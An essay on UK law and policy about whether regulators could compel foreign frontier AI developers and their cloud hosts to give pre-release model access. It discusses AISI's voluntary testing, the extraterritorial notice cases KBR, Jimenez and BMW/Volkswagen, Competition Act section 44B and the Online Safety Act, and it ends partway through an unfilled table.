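# How Far UK Notices Can Reach Foreign AI Developers and Their Cloud Hosts

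## What an access notice would demand, and where the developers are

A regulatory notice is a written demand that a public body sends to a named person under a power given by Parliament. Ofcom, the communications regulator, sends notices to social media companies, and the Information Commissioner sends them to firms that handle personal data. These notices all work in much the same way. The regulator names an addressee, meaning the legal person the notice binds, and sets out a demand with a deadline, such as producing documents, answering questions or letting the regulator's staff inspect a system. The notice is binding because an addressee who ignores it or answers falsely faces a sanction, usually a fine and sometimes a criminal charge.

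An access notice would apply this tool to a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. No UK statute yet provides for one. A mild version would demand only the developer's own test results, a description of the safeguards and the planned release date. A stronger one would oblige the developer to let government testers query the model for some weeks before release, perhaps in a version without its trained refusals, since a tester who wants to know whether a model could help design a pathogen learns little if it refuses to answer. The most intrusive version would demand the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever holds them in usable form can run it. Different demands would have to go to different recipients. A London office might hold the test results but be unable to give an outsider access to an unreleased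 model. To secure that access, the notice has to bind someone with control, meaning the legal right or practical ability to obtain the document or operate the system.

### Testing by agreement

The UK currently gets access to frontier models through voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, tests the models under these agreements. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. It has no power to make anyone cooperate, and MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that it "is not a regulator".

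Labour went into the 2024 election promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise in softer words. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations. The government never introduced the bill, and the plan lapsed.

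In May 2026 the government told Parliament that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. "Engaged with" is a loose phrase, and outsiders had little chance to check what the engagement involved. In January 2026 an MP had asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their models that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests.

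In July, a committee chair put it to Narayan that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks", according to oral evidence published by UK Parliament. If that is right, a developer's willingness to give access is not always enough, because its own government may intervene.

In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also described it as the company's decision not to submit the model. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports followed later that month that AISI would not get to test new models from either OpenAI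 or Anthropic, the second such refusal by Anthropic.

AISI regained some access. On 12 October Narayan told MPs that ministers had spent several weeks working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" for AISI before release. The talks had run from a royal gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. Narayan said AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) repeated this the same day. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the statement left open whether Anthropic or OpenAI had changed course. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by December AISI had at least tested two OpenAI tools, which broke its hardest hacking test in five hours.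 Restoring access took weeks of ministerial diplomacy, and under the voluntary system nothing obliges a company to grant it again for its next model.

### The committee and the ministers

The committee's report, published on 18 November 2026, listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The second is the "lack of statutory powers for model access". The committee reasoned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release", nor does it guarantee disclosure of incidents or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The MPs listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap. A regulator that can only demand access could find out that a model is dangerous but be unable to stop its release.

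Firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, and the MPs on the committee described those firms as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Taken literally, that would undermine most of their own recommendations, which include targeted legislation and a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. It also overstates the legal barrier. A foreign headquarters makes a company harder to reach, but plenty of UK statutes bind foreign companies that do business with people in Britain. The phrase is better read as a warning about practical difficulty, and the committee seems to have treated it that way. Alongside the domestic measures, it called for evidence on a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when the UK holds the G20 presidency.

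The minister, Narayan, has kept legislation open without committing to it. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference around the same time, Narayan would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) cautioned that AI's challenges "cannot be addressed by a single country alone" and later promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary". The only relevant bill in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill now in the Lords, protects essential services. The AI additions that ministers are considering for it concern incidents and near misses more than access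 before release.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further in a BBC interview on 6 December, saying that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away. He worried that Britain might lose access to the frontier models if it took a legal step. Constantin also relayed a Guardian report that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created.

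This concern combines two separate losses. AISI's testers could lose their early access to models, and British businesses and the public could lose the models themselves if a developer decides that the UK market is not worth the trouble. The September refusals weaken the first worry, since developers withheld models from AISI with no law in place, but they don't remove it. A company irritated by a new statute might refuse more often or share only the minimum. The second worry depends on how much a developer earns in Britain and how much a notice would cost it, and Reynolds estimated neither. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is a sound point about products on the UK market, but it has less force for a model that has not been released anywhere, which is the kind an access notice would target.

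Narayan offered a small counterexample in the October speech, when he boasted that he had stood up to "the richest man in the world" and seen the British position "upheld in practice". He was presumably referring to Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot. If so, a foreign developer gave way to British pressure, though over a service that people in Britain were already using.

### Where the developers are

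The parent developer, meaning the company that trains a model and controls its weights, is American in five of the six cases below. All six developers are foreign, but they do very different amounts of business in Britain.

| Developer | Home of the parent | Footing in the UK | Where the models run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | London office | Microsoft's cloud, with others including Oracle and Amazon |
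| Anthropic | United States | London office | Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds |
| Google | United States | Google DeepMind, with its headquarters in London | Google's own data centres |
| Meta | United States | London engineering and sales offices | Largely Meta's own data centres; anyone's, for the Llama models whose weights it has published |
| xAI | United States, as part of SpaceX | London office of X, the social network in the same group | Largely its own data centres |
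| DeepSeek | China | Reaches UK users through its app and free downloads | Its own service, or any computer powerful enough to run the downloaded weights |

Google is hard to classify as either British or foreign. DeepMind began as a London start-up in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's UK company employs many of the people who build Gemini, so a notice addressed to it would reach people who know how the model works, but the American parent may have the final say over the model's release. For years, the UK company's accounts have shown it earning its money by selling research services to other companies in the Alphabet group, which suggests that it is more a laboratory working for its owner than a business that decides whether to release its own product.

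For Anthropic, the evidence leans the other way. Its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, wrote to Byrne on 4 December and signed as an officer of the American parent, Anthropic PBC (public benefit corporation) (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The signature is weak evidence of which company employs White, but it does show that a senior person responsible for Britain speaks for the parent when replying to Parliament.

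A developer's UK affiliate (a UK company or branch in the developer's group) may do research, sell subscriptions, lobby ministers or combine these. A regulator can look up its directors, accounts and registered address at Companies House, the public register of UK companies, but cannot learn from the filings there whether anyone at the affiliate can operate an unreleased model.

The UK affiliate may also not be the company that contracts with British customers. After Brexit, Google and then Facebook moved their UK users' contracts from Irish subsidiaries to the American parents. OpenAI and Anthropic have Irish companies for European business. A customer in Leeds who pays for a chatbot may therefore have a contract with a company in Dublin or California rather than the London office, and the group can change that by rewriting its terms of service. If a statute addressed notices to "the company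 that contracts with UK users", the developer could choose which company received them.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud hosts, companies whose computers are used to train, store or run models. Some of these hosts have large UK operations, but a host's data centre in Slough may not contain the model a regulator wants to see. Hosts also have limited technical ability to see their customers' models.

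Where a model was trained can matter as much as where its developer is registered. Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI for allegedly copying its pictures to train an image generator. Although Stability AI is a London company, Getty abandoned that part of the claim because, by the time of the trial, it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, as Breese recounts. An access power that depended on training taking place in the UK would have the same problem with nearly every frontier model.

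DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, is an extreme case. It publishes the weights of its models, so a British firm can download one and run it on its own machines without signing a contract with DeepSeek or paying it. The committee singled out Chinese open-weight models as easy to adopt and hard to control once released, and Narayan said in October that open distribution makes it "impossible to be an isolated island". The UK government doesn't need a notice to get such a model after release, because AISI can download it like anyone else. A notice would be useful for getting access before publication, but the company may have no office, bank account or employee in Britain.

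### Binding, telling and compelling

Much of the argument about whether Britain "can" regulate foreign developers confuses three separate questions. The first is whom the law may bind, which lawyers call the power to prescribe. The second is service, which is how the regulator formally notifies the addressee of the demand and starts the deadline. The third is the power to enforce, which is what the state can do if a properly notified addressee still refuses to comply.

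On the first question, Parliament has very wide freedom. In the standard illustration, from the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings, Parliament could make it an offence to smoke in the streets of Paris. English courts would treat it as an offence, even though the smoker would be unaware of it and French police would not enforce it. Parliament could likewise pass an Act that binds DeepSeek. Whether a particular Act does so depends on its words, and whether it would affect DeepSeek in practice depends on the other two questions.

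Taken literally, Reynolds's claim that no one country could pass a law on pre-release testing is wrong, because Parliament could pass one in a week. His real objection is that developers might then refuse to comply or withdraw, and Britain might have too little leverage over them to do anything about it. The committee's remark about jurisdictional reach also makes better sense as a remark about enforcement.

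Byrne's exchange with Anthropic shows that a developer can receive a request for information and still refuse it. On 27 November, Byrne wrote about redactions in a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data and documents for the report. Within a week, White replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The company accepted that withholding it makes METR's work harder for others to verify. Byrne had no difficulty reaching Anthropic, and the information plainly existed in a form that an outsider could read, but the letter mentions no legal penalty for refusing to provide it.

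An access notice would attach a penalty to that refusal. How much the penalty would matter depends on what the recipient has within reach of a British court. Google has a laboratory in London and a large UK business to protect, while a developer whose only link with Britain is a file that people there can download has almost nothing to lose.

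## How courts decide whether a notice power reaches abroad

Parliament can bind people in other countries, but many Acts do not specify whether they do so. A typical notice power lets a regulator demand documents from "any person" without specifying where that person must be. If a foreign company challenges a notice, judges must decide what Parliament intended. They start with the presumption against extraterritoriality, the rule that a UK statute does not apply to foreigners abroad unless its words or purpose show that it does.

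### The presumption

A court should assume that Parliament did not mean to affect another country's people on foreign soil unless something indicates that it did. Lord Rodger gave the usual explanation in *Al-Skeini*, a 2007 case about whether the Human Rights Act covered the conduct of British troops in Iraq. He said that asserting authority over such people would usually be "objectionable in terms of international comity and futile in practice", a passage the Court of Appeal quoted in *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024). Comity is the respect that states show for each other's authority, and it is looser than a rule of law. Lord Rodger reasoned that a sensible legislature would usually want to avoid both problems.

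Because the presumption is about what Parliament meant, clear words in an Act override it, even if another state objects. It is also much weaker for British people and companies, because international law accepts that a state has an interest in how its own nationals behave abroad. An "extent" clause providing that an Act extends to England and Wales establishes which legal system the Act belongs to, but does not help decide whether the Act binds a company in Texas.

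Parliament can displace the presumption expressly or by implication, and two sections of the same Act can differ in reach. The offence of torture in the Criminal Justice Act 1988 expressly covers acts in the United Kingdom "or elsewhere", and the Bribery Act 2010 covers some acts abroad by people with a "close connection" to the UK, as defined in the Act. The Court of Appeal described the threshold for displacing the presumption by implication as "relatively high". Judges look at the purpose of the power and ask whether it could work without reaching abroad. They also consider whether anyone could enforce it there, how the legislation developed, how reaching abroad would affect comity, and whether disobedience is a crime.

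### *KBR*: an American parent and a criminal penalty

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) investigates and prosecutes large cases of fraud and bribery. Under section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987, its director can send a written notice requiring the person under investigation "or any other person" to produce documents. Ignoring the notice without a reasonable excuse is an offence that carries up to six months in prison.

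In 2017 the SFO was investigating Kellogg Brown and Root Ltd, a British company in an American engineering group, over suspected bribes to Unaoil, an energy business based in Monaco. According to 2 Bedford Row, a London barristers' chambers, the suspect payments exceeded $23 million, and the treasury department of the American parent, KBR, Inc, had approved and processed them. The British company answered a first notice with some documents and said the parent held any others in the United States. The SFO then insisted that officers of the parent attend a meeting in London, where it handed one of them a second notice, addressed to KBR, Inc. The parent had no fixed place of business in the UK and had never carried on business there. It asked the High Court to quash the notice.

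The High Court upheld the notice in 2018. The judges thought it "scarcely credible" that a British company could defeat a notice by keeping its files on a foreign server, so they concluded that the section must have some reach abroad. They limited that reach to foreign companies with a "sufficient connection" to the UK, and found that the parent had one because of its part in the payments.

Five justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021). Lord Lloyd-Jones, who gave the judgment, found nothing in section 2(3) about foreign companies holding documents abroad. Furlong (2021), in *International investigations, extraterritoriality and the limits of section 2 orders*, contrasts this with the Companies Act 1985, in which Parliament expressly let trade officials demand documents from foreign companies that carried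 on business in Great Britain or had once done so.

The example of the foreign server did not help the SFO either. Kelly, Gadhia and colleagues (2021) explain in *U.K. Supreme Court Limits the Extraterritorial Powers of the Serious Fraud Office* that a British company in that position only has to bring its own document back to the UK. The example therefore does not show whether a notice can reach a foreign company that has never done business in the UK.

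Lord Lloyd-Jones saw more force in the argument from purpose. Serious fraud often crosses borders, so a power to investigate it might be ineffective if limited to the UK. But the history of the Act suggested that Parliament had chosen another solution, mutual legal assistance, under which one state asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case. This system includes safeguards, such as limits on how the requesting state may use a document and rules for returning it. Lord Lloyd-Jones thought it "inherently improbable" that Parliament had refined this system while leaving the SFO free to bypass it by issuing a notice.

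An earlier Supreme Court decision, *Serious Organised Crime Agency v Perry* (2012), supported the same conclusion. The agency had sought information from a man convicted of pension fraud in Israel and from his family, who lived abroad but had assets in the UK. Lord Phillips wrote that requiring people abroad to provide information, under threat of prosecution, would be "a particularly startling breach of international law".

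The justices also rejected the "sufficient connection" test. Courts apply a similar test under insolvency law, but there a judge decides whether to make an order and can refuse if the link with the UK is too weak. Section 2(3) gives the power to the SFO itself, so no judge would exercise that discretion. The phrase was also uncertain, and reading it into the section would involve "illegitimately re-writing the statute". If a statute does not specify whether a notice power reaches abroad, the regulator therefore cannot count on a court to add a compromise that Parliament left out.

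The decision is narrower than it may look, because KBR, Inc had no presence in the UK. Kelly and colleagues think it leaves open whether a foreign company with a UK presence can be compelled to produce documents held overseas, and 2 Bedford Row thinks the SFO could probably compel such a company to do so. Some AI developers may be in this position. An American parent that contracts directly with British customers is more plausibly doing business in Britain than KBR, Inc was.

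### *Jimenez*: a taxpayer in Dubai

The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had more success with a power that also had no stated territorial scope. Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008 lets it send a taxpayer a notice demanding information it reasonably needs to check their tax position. Tony Jimenez, a British national who had lived in the UK, said he was now resident in Dubai, and HMRC wanted to know whether he had given up his UK residence. According to RPC's *Jimenez* (2019), HMRC wrote to him in Dubai in May 2016 to demand details of his bank accounts and a list of his trips to Britain from 2004 to 2013.

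The High Court quashed the notice, and HSF Kramer's *The extra-territorial reach of HMRC's investigatory powers* (2019) sets out the reasoning. HMRC could use tax treaties to ask foreign authorities for information, so limiting the power to the UK would not defeat the schedule's purpose. The schedule also contains powers to inspect premises, and the judge thought it would "raise eyebrows" to suggest that Parliament meant officials to use those abroad. The penalties for ignoring a notice also looked like an attempt to enforce British law on another state's territory.

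In 2019 the Court of Appeal disagreed and restored the notice. Many people who owe UK tax live abroad, so the judges thought it unlikely that Parliament had wanted the power to check on them to apply only within the UK. The notice power could apply abroad even if the inspection powers did not. Lord Justice Patten, whom Pinsent Masons' *HMRC allowed to request documents from person abroad says Court of Appeal* quotes at length, relied mainly on the fact that only someone who is or may be a UK taxpayer can receive this kind of notice, wherever they live. Lord Justice Leggatt did not accept that posting a letter to a person in a foreign state violated that state's sovereignty.

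Patten conceded that HMRC could not collect its penalties in Dubai. But many taxpayers who move abroad keep assets in the UK, and the risk to those assets gives them a reason to answer a notice. The penalties were small, at £300 initially and then £60 a day, though HMRC could ask a tribunal for up to £1,000 a day if the taxpayer kept refusing.

The argument that a treaty offered another way to get the evidence looks weaker on the facts than in principle. HSF Kramer notes that the treaty with the United Arab Emirates generally did not cover tax years that began before 2017, so it would have been little use for records from 2004 to 2013.

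*Jimenez* concerned a taxpayer's own affairs and left open whether HMRC could send notices to third parties abroad, such as a foreign bank. A tax tribunal soon allowed a third-party notice of this kind, relying on the "sufficient connection" test from the High Court's ruling in *KBR*. Regulation Tomorrow's *HMRC information notice held to have extraterritorial effect* (2019) described a trend of English courts supporting the authorities' claims that their powers reach abroad. The Supreme Court rejected the test in 2021. It distinguished *Jimenez* rather than overruling it, because the taxpayer power applied only to people who were or might be liable to UK tax and ignoring the notice was not a crime.

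### BMW and Volkswagen: German parents of British companies

In March 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into whether vehicle manufacturers had colluded over the recycling of old cars and vans. BMW and Volkswagen were among the suspects. Their German parent companies had British subsidiaries but no branch or office in the UK. The CMA believed the manufacturers had agreed important parts of the cartel abroad before carrying them out in Britain.

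Section 26 of the Competition Act 1998 lets the CMA require "any person" to produce documents for an investigation. In April the CMA issued notices to BMW and Volkswagen that covered their British subsidiaries, their German parents and all other companies in the same "undertaking", competition law's term for an economic unit that may include several companies of one group. BMW's parent refused to respond further, saying that the CMA had no power to compel it and that volunteering the material might breach German and EU data protection law. The CMA fined it £30,000 plus £15,000 a day, the most the Act then allowed. BMW appealed against the fine, and Volkswagen applied for judicial review of its notice.

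The manufacturers won the first round in February 2023, when the Competition Appeal Tribunal decided *Bayerische Motoren Werke AG v Competition and Markets Authority*. The tribunal's president also decided Volkswagen's case, sitting as a High Court judge. The tribunal thought it "obviously wrong" to read "any person" as including people with no territorial connection to the UK. It called the CMA's approach "aggressively extraterritorial", because a notice to one British subsidiary would oblige every company in a worldwide group to respond, including companies that had never heard from the CMA. The CMA argued that the ban on cartels applied abroad and that its powers of investigation should match. The tribunal gave this argument very little weight, since an investigation comes before anyone has established an infringement and may find none.

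The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2024, putting much more weight on the link between the Act's ban on anti-competitive agreements and the power to investigate them. Section 2 prohibits agreements that restrict competition in the UK if the parties carry them out there or intend to, so a foreign company can break it without premises in the UK. Section 25 lets the CMA investigate when it reasonably suspects such an agreement, so it covers the same companies. The notice power in section 26 supports those investigations. The judges said they would need a clear indication that Parliament had meant section 26 to have a shorter reach than the other two sections, and they found none.

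The judges also worried that if the CMA could send notices only to people with a UK connection, conspirators could meet abroad, leave the evidence there and be almost immune from investigation. On comity, they relied on the word "may" in section 26, which means the CMA has no duty to use the power abroad and can hold back when another state might object. The CMA's barrister accepted that a dawn raid on foreign premises was "out of the question".

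The considerations that had counted against the SFO were largely absent in the CMA's case. Parliament had not created an alternative to section 26 for obtaining competition evidence from abroad. The CMA had signed a memorandum with the American, Australian, New Zealand and Canadian authorities in 2020, but it was an administrative document, and the parties never concluded the model agreement on investigative help it contained. Refusing to comply with a section 26 notice had once been a crime, but Parliament had since replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one, and the judges considered the law as it stood when the CMA acted.

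The Court of Appeal also ruled that a company that receives a notice sent to its undertaking has to answer for documents held anywhere in that undertaking. The Competition Act defines "person" to include an undertaking, and the companies in an undertaking are jointly responsible for meeting its obligations. The recipient therefore cannot argue, as BMW's British subsidiary did, that it has no right to demand its parent's files. Fairness still requires the CMA to bring the notice to the attention of the companies it binds, and a company that truly did not know how far its group extended might have a reasonable excuse.

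This ruling depends on a special concept developed over decades of European case law. An AI statute that applied to a "person" would not have the same effect, because the ordinary meaning of "person" includes a company but treats each company in a group separately.

### What separates the three decisions

| | *KBR* | *Jimenez* | BMW and Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the notice | American parent of a British company | British national living in Dubai | German parents of British companies |
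| Tie to the UK | Part in payments by a UK subsidiary; no UK business of its own | Possible liability to UK tax | Suspected part in a cartel carried out in the UK |
| Penalty for refusing | Criminal | Civil | Civil |
| Another route to the evidence | Mutual legal assistance | Tax treaty, with large gaps | No equivalent system |
| Did the power reach abroad? | No | Yes | Yes |

KBR, Inc and the German manufacturers all had UK subsidiaries but no UK office of their own, so corporate structure does not explain these results. It is more useful to ask whether UK law already claimed to govern the recipient's affairs. Jimenez might owe British tax, and the manufacturers might have broken British competition law from Germany. Each notice helped the regulator check compliance with a rule that applied to the recipient. The SFO's power, by contrast, covers anyone who holds a relevant document, whether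 or not any British rule applies to them.

The criminal penalty clearly weakened the SFO's case, though it is hard to tell how much. The Supreme Court cited it among its reasons for following *Perry* and for distinguishing *Jimenez*. Yet the Court of Appeal did not think the criminal penalty in the original Competition Act would have been decisive.

The availability of mutual legal assistance probably mattered most in *KBR*. Lord Lloyd-Jones was willing in principle to infer a wider reach from the purpose of the Act, but declined because Parliament had provided for mutual legal assistance as another way to get the evidence. Without it, the case would have been much closer.

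### Whether the car-maker ruling conflicts with *KBR*

After losing in the Court of Appeal, BMW questioned whether the decision conformed with *KBR*, according to City AM's *CMA wins appeal in bid to get overseas data from BMW*. If it does not, *KBR* prevails because the Supreme Court, which decided it, is the higher court.

BMW's criticism of the reasoning had some merit. In *KBR*, the justices looked for a sign that Parliament intended the power to reach foreign companies. The Court of Appeal found that sign in sections 2 and 25, then required a clear indication that section 26 was different. That comes close to reversing the presumption, and it fits poorly with the warning in *KBR* that provisions of the same Act need not have the same reach. The evasion argument is no stronger for cartels than for fraud, because fraudsters can also keep their documents abroad.

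The courts' results are easier to reconcile than their reasoning, at least for companies under suspicion. Parliament had tied the ban on cartels to their effects and implementation in the UK, and had given the CMA no treaty system to use instead of notices. This is a reasonable basis for inferring that Parliament wanted the CMA to be able to question suspected companies abroad.

The case for sending a notice to a foreign company is weaker when nobody suspects the company. For example, a Japanese supplier with no British business might happen to have received a revealing email. The Court of Appeal's reading would include the supplier because it is "any person", even though its conduct gives no grounds for complaint under British competition law. The tribunal's alarm seems more justified in such a case.

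The Supreme Court has not decided how far section 26 reaches or whether a notice can bind a whole undertaking. It gave permission to appeal on both questions, according to Hausfeld's *2024 Year in Review*, but BMW then settled. The CMA announced on 4 June 2025 that BMW had withdrawn its appeal and that the penalty was now zero, on its case page *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features*. The Supreme Court's page for Volkswagen's appeal, *R (on the application of Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft) v Competition and Markets Authority*, lists neither a hearing nor a judgment. The Court of Appeal's decision remains the leading authority on section 26 as it stood in 2022.

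### The 2024 amendment

The tribunal's ruling against the CMA prompted the government to add express words about the power's reach abroad to a bill already under way, according to the law firm Ashurst, and the government kept them after the CMA won its appeal. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024) put them into the Competition Act as section 44B. The relevant part of the Act came into force on 1 January 2025 (Green, White and colleagues, *A New Legal Dawn for Big Tech in the UK*, 2025).

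Section 44B provides that the CMA can send a section 26 notice to a person outside the UK and demand documents held outside the UK. The person must either be under investigation or have a "UK connection". Four kinds of people have one:

- UK nationals
- individuals who habitually live in the UK
- bodies incorporated under the law of any part of the UK
- anyone who carries on business in the UK

The Supreme Court refused to create a connection test for the SFO, partly because the phrase was so vague. Parliament has now created one for the CMA and defined it, and the hypothetical Japanese supplier would fall outside that definition. But the section also preserves any other power the CMA has to send notices abroad, so the CMA could still argue that the Court of Appeal's wider reading applies.

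Under the 2024 Act, the conditions depend on the type of inquiry. In a merger case, the CMA can also send notices to foreign companies involved in the merger, even if they have no UK connection. In a market study, which examines how a market works without accusing anyone of breaking the law, the recipient must have a UK connection. Market study notices are the closest of these to an access notice, because a regulator would want to test a new AI model without first suspecting its developer of an offence.

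Section 111 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* applies the Act's rules on digital markets, which target the largest technology companies, to people outside the UK unless the Act states otherwise. But the CMA can send a notice abroad only to listed classes of people, including companies in a group that it has designated for special regulation.

### What a silent AI access power would risk

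Suppose an AI Act let a regulator require "any person" to provide access to a frontier model before release, but had no provision on whether that power applied abroad. An American developer with a London subsidiary could argue that it was in the same position as KBR, Inc, particularly if the American parent did no business of its own in Britain.

The regulator could fairly answer that most frontier developers are foreign, so a power limited to the UK would miss most of the models that worried Parliament. Mutual legal assistance would be no substitute, because it exists to collect evidence of crimes and cannot help a tester who wants to examine an unreleased model. The developer might point to AISI's voluntary agreements as an alternative, but those are administrative arrangements, like the CMA's memorandum with its foreign counterparts, from which the Court of Appeal drew no conclusion about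 Parliament's intentions.

The rest of the Act could determine whether the access power reaches abroad. A criminal penalty for refusing access would make the power more like those in *KBR* and *Perry*. If the Act contained only an access power, the regulator also could not use the CMA's best argument, which started from a ban that already applied abroad. It could use that argument if the Act first imposed a safety duty on foreign developers whose models are used in Britain, or are about to be, and then gave the regulator the access power to check compliance.

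Courts might also treat access to a model differently from information about it. All three decisions concerned documents or information. Letting British testers run an unreleased model in a Virginia data centre is closer to an inspection, and even the Court of Appeal in *Jimenez* thought that Parliament had probably confined HMRC's inspection powers to premises in the UK. If a statute doesn't say whether a power applies abroad, a judge could accept that the power covers a developer's test results there but doubt that it covers access to the model.

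Since 2024, it would also be harder to excuse an AI Act that did not say whether its notices reach abroad. Section 44B deals with the problem in less than a page, and a developer's lawyers would ask why Parliament had not used similar words.

The regulator might well win in court, but probably too late. The SFO gave KBR, Inc its notice in July 2017 and learned in February 2021 that it was invalid. HMRC waited from May 2016 until 2019 for the Court of Appeal to uphold its notice to Jimenez. The CMA sent its notice to BMW in April 2022, and BMW did not drop its last appeal until June 2025. An access notice has to work in the weeks before a model is released, and by the end of a dispute that long, the public would have been using the model for years.

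## UK-link tests in the Online Safety Act and data protection law

Parliament can prevent much of this litigation by writing a UK link into a statute. A UK link is the connection with the UK that a foreign person or service must have before the statute's duties or powers apply to it. The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), which Ofcom enforces, requires online services to protect their users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Its link test already covers many foreign technology companies. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs, expects the Act to be fully in operation by mid-2027, but the link test has applied since the Act became law in October 2023.

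### Which services have a link with the UK

The *Online Safety Act 2023* regulates services, whereas an access notice would be about a model. Section 3 defines the two main kinds of service. A user-to-user service is an internet service on which one user may come across content that another user has created, uploaded or shared there. A service qualifies if it has a sharing feature, even if nobody uses it or shared content is a tiny part of the service. A search service is an internet service that is or includes a search engine. The Act has separate rules for services that publish pornography.

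Under section 4, the main duties apply to a user-to-user or search service that has links with the UK, unless an exemption covers it. Any one of three links will do:

- The service has a significant number of UK users.
- UK users are one of its target markets, or its only one.
- Individuals can use it in the UK, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to individuals there.

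None of these links depends on where the company has its headquarters, offices or servers. Section 4 sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" number of UK users, so whether a small forum has enough is open to argument, though a social network with millions clearly does. The target-market link depends on the provider's own choices, such as charging in pounds or advertising in Britain.

The third link requires no such choice. A forum can meet it even if its owner has never considered Britain, provided that people in Britain can open the site and its content is dangerous enough. Ofcom needs only reasonable grounds to believe the risk exists, so it can act before anyone has been hurt. But the risk has to come from what users post or what a search returns, so a model would not meet the test merely because it might help someone attack a power grid.

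### Who has to answer Ofcom

Section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom demand any information it requires for its online safety work, or for deciding whether to do some of that work. It can send a notice to:

- a provider of a user-to-user or search service
- a provider of a service that publishes pornography
- a business that supports a regulated service or gives people access to it, such as a payment company or an app store
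- anyone who was in one of these positions at the time the information relates to
- anyone else who appears to Ofcom to have the information, or to be able to obtain or generate it

The first of these categories isn't limited to regulated services. As worded, it lets Ofcom ask a foreign forum how many UK users it has before deciding whether the forum has a UK link. If the power covered only regulated services, the forum could refuse to answer by claiming it had no link, even though only it held the figures needed to check that claim. A regulator of AI developers would have the same difficulty, since only the developer knows which models it is training and where it plans to sell them.

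Ofcom can require a recipient to create information and hand over existing documents. It can also require service providers and supporting businesses to let an authorised person watch remotely, in real time, as a service's algorithms operate or the company runs a test. This is fairly close to an access notice, though the company runs the test and the authorised person only watches. Ofcom authorises that person in writing, and section 100 does not require them to be Ofcom staff, so Ofcom could perhaps authorise a specialist from AISI. The demand would still have to serve Ofcom's online safety functions and be proportionate to them.

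Ofcom cannot use its remote viewing power against people who fall only within the last category. Suppose a small British company runs a chatbot on a model it rents from an American developer. Ofcom could ask the developer for information about the model, but if the developer provides no relevant service itself, Ofcom could not make it demonstrate the model.

Section 204 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* also expressly extends the Act to services provided from outside the UK, and lets Ofcom demand documents held overseas and summon people overseas for interview. The documents provision refers to "information notices", a term that section 102 uses for notices under section 100. Section 205 applies the offences for disobeying such notices to acts "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", and counts a failure to act as an act. A manager in California who ignores a notice can therefore commit a British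 offence.

The criminal penalty that counted against the SFO in *KBR* would not help a company resisting Ofcom, because Parliament has expressly made disobedience abroad a crime. It remains uncertain whether Ofcom can demand information from a foreign company that holds useful information but provides no online service. Section 204 mentions foreign services and foreign documents but not this kind of recipient, and section 100 has no equivalent of the "UK connection" that Parliament later wrote into the Competition Act. Section 205 suggests that Parliament meant to include such a company, but the company would have grounds to argue otherwise.

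### Which AI products come under the Act

The Act's current duties have no general category for AI, so whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that AI-generated material counts as user-generated content once a user shares it with others on a service, just as a photograph would. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) says a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

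This gives the following results for products that otherwise have a UK link:

| Product | Covered in December 2026? | Why |
|---|---|---|
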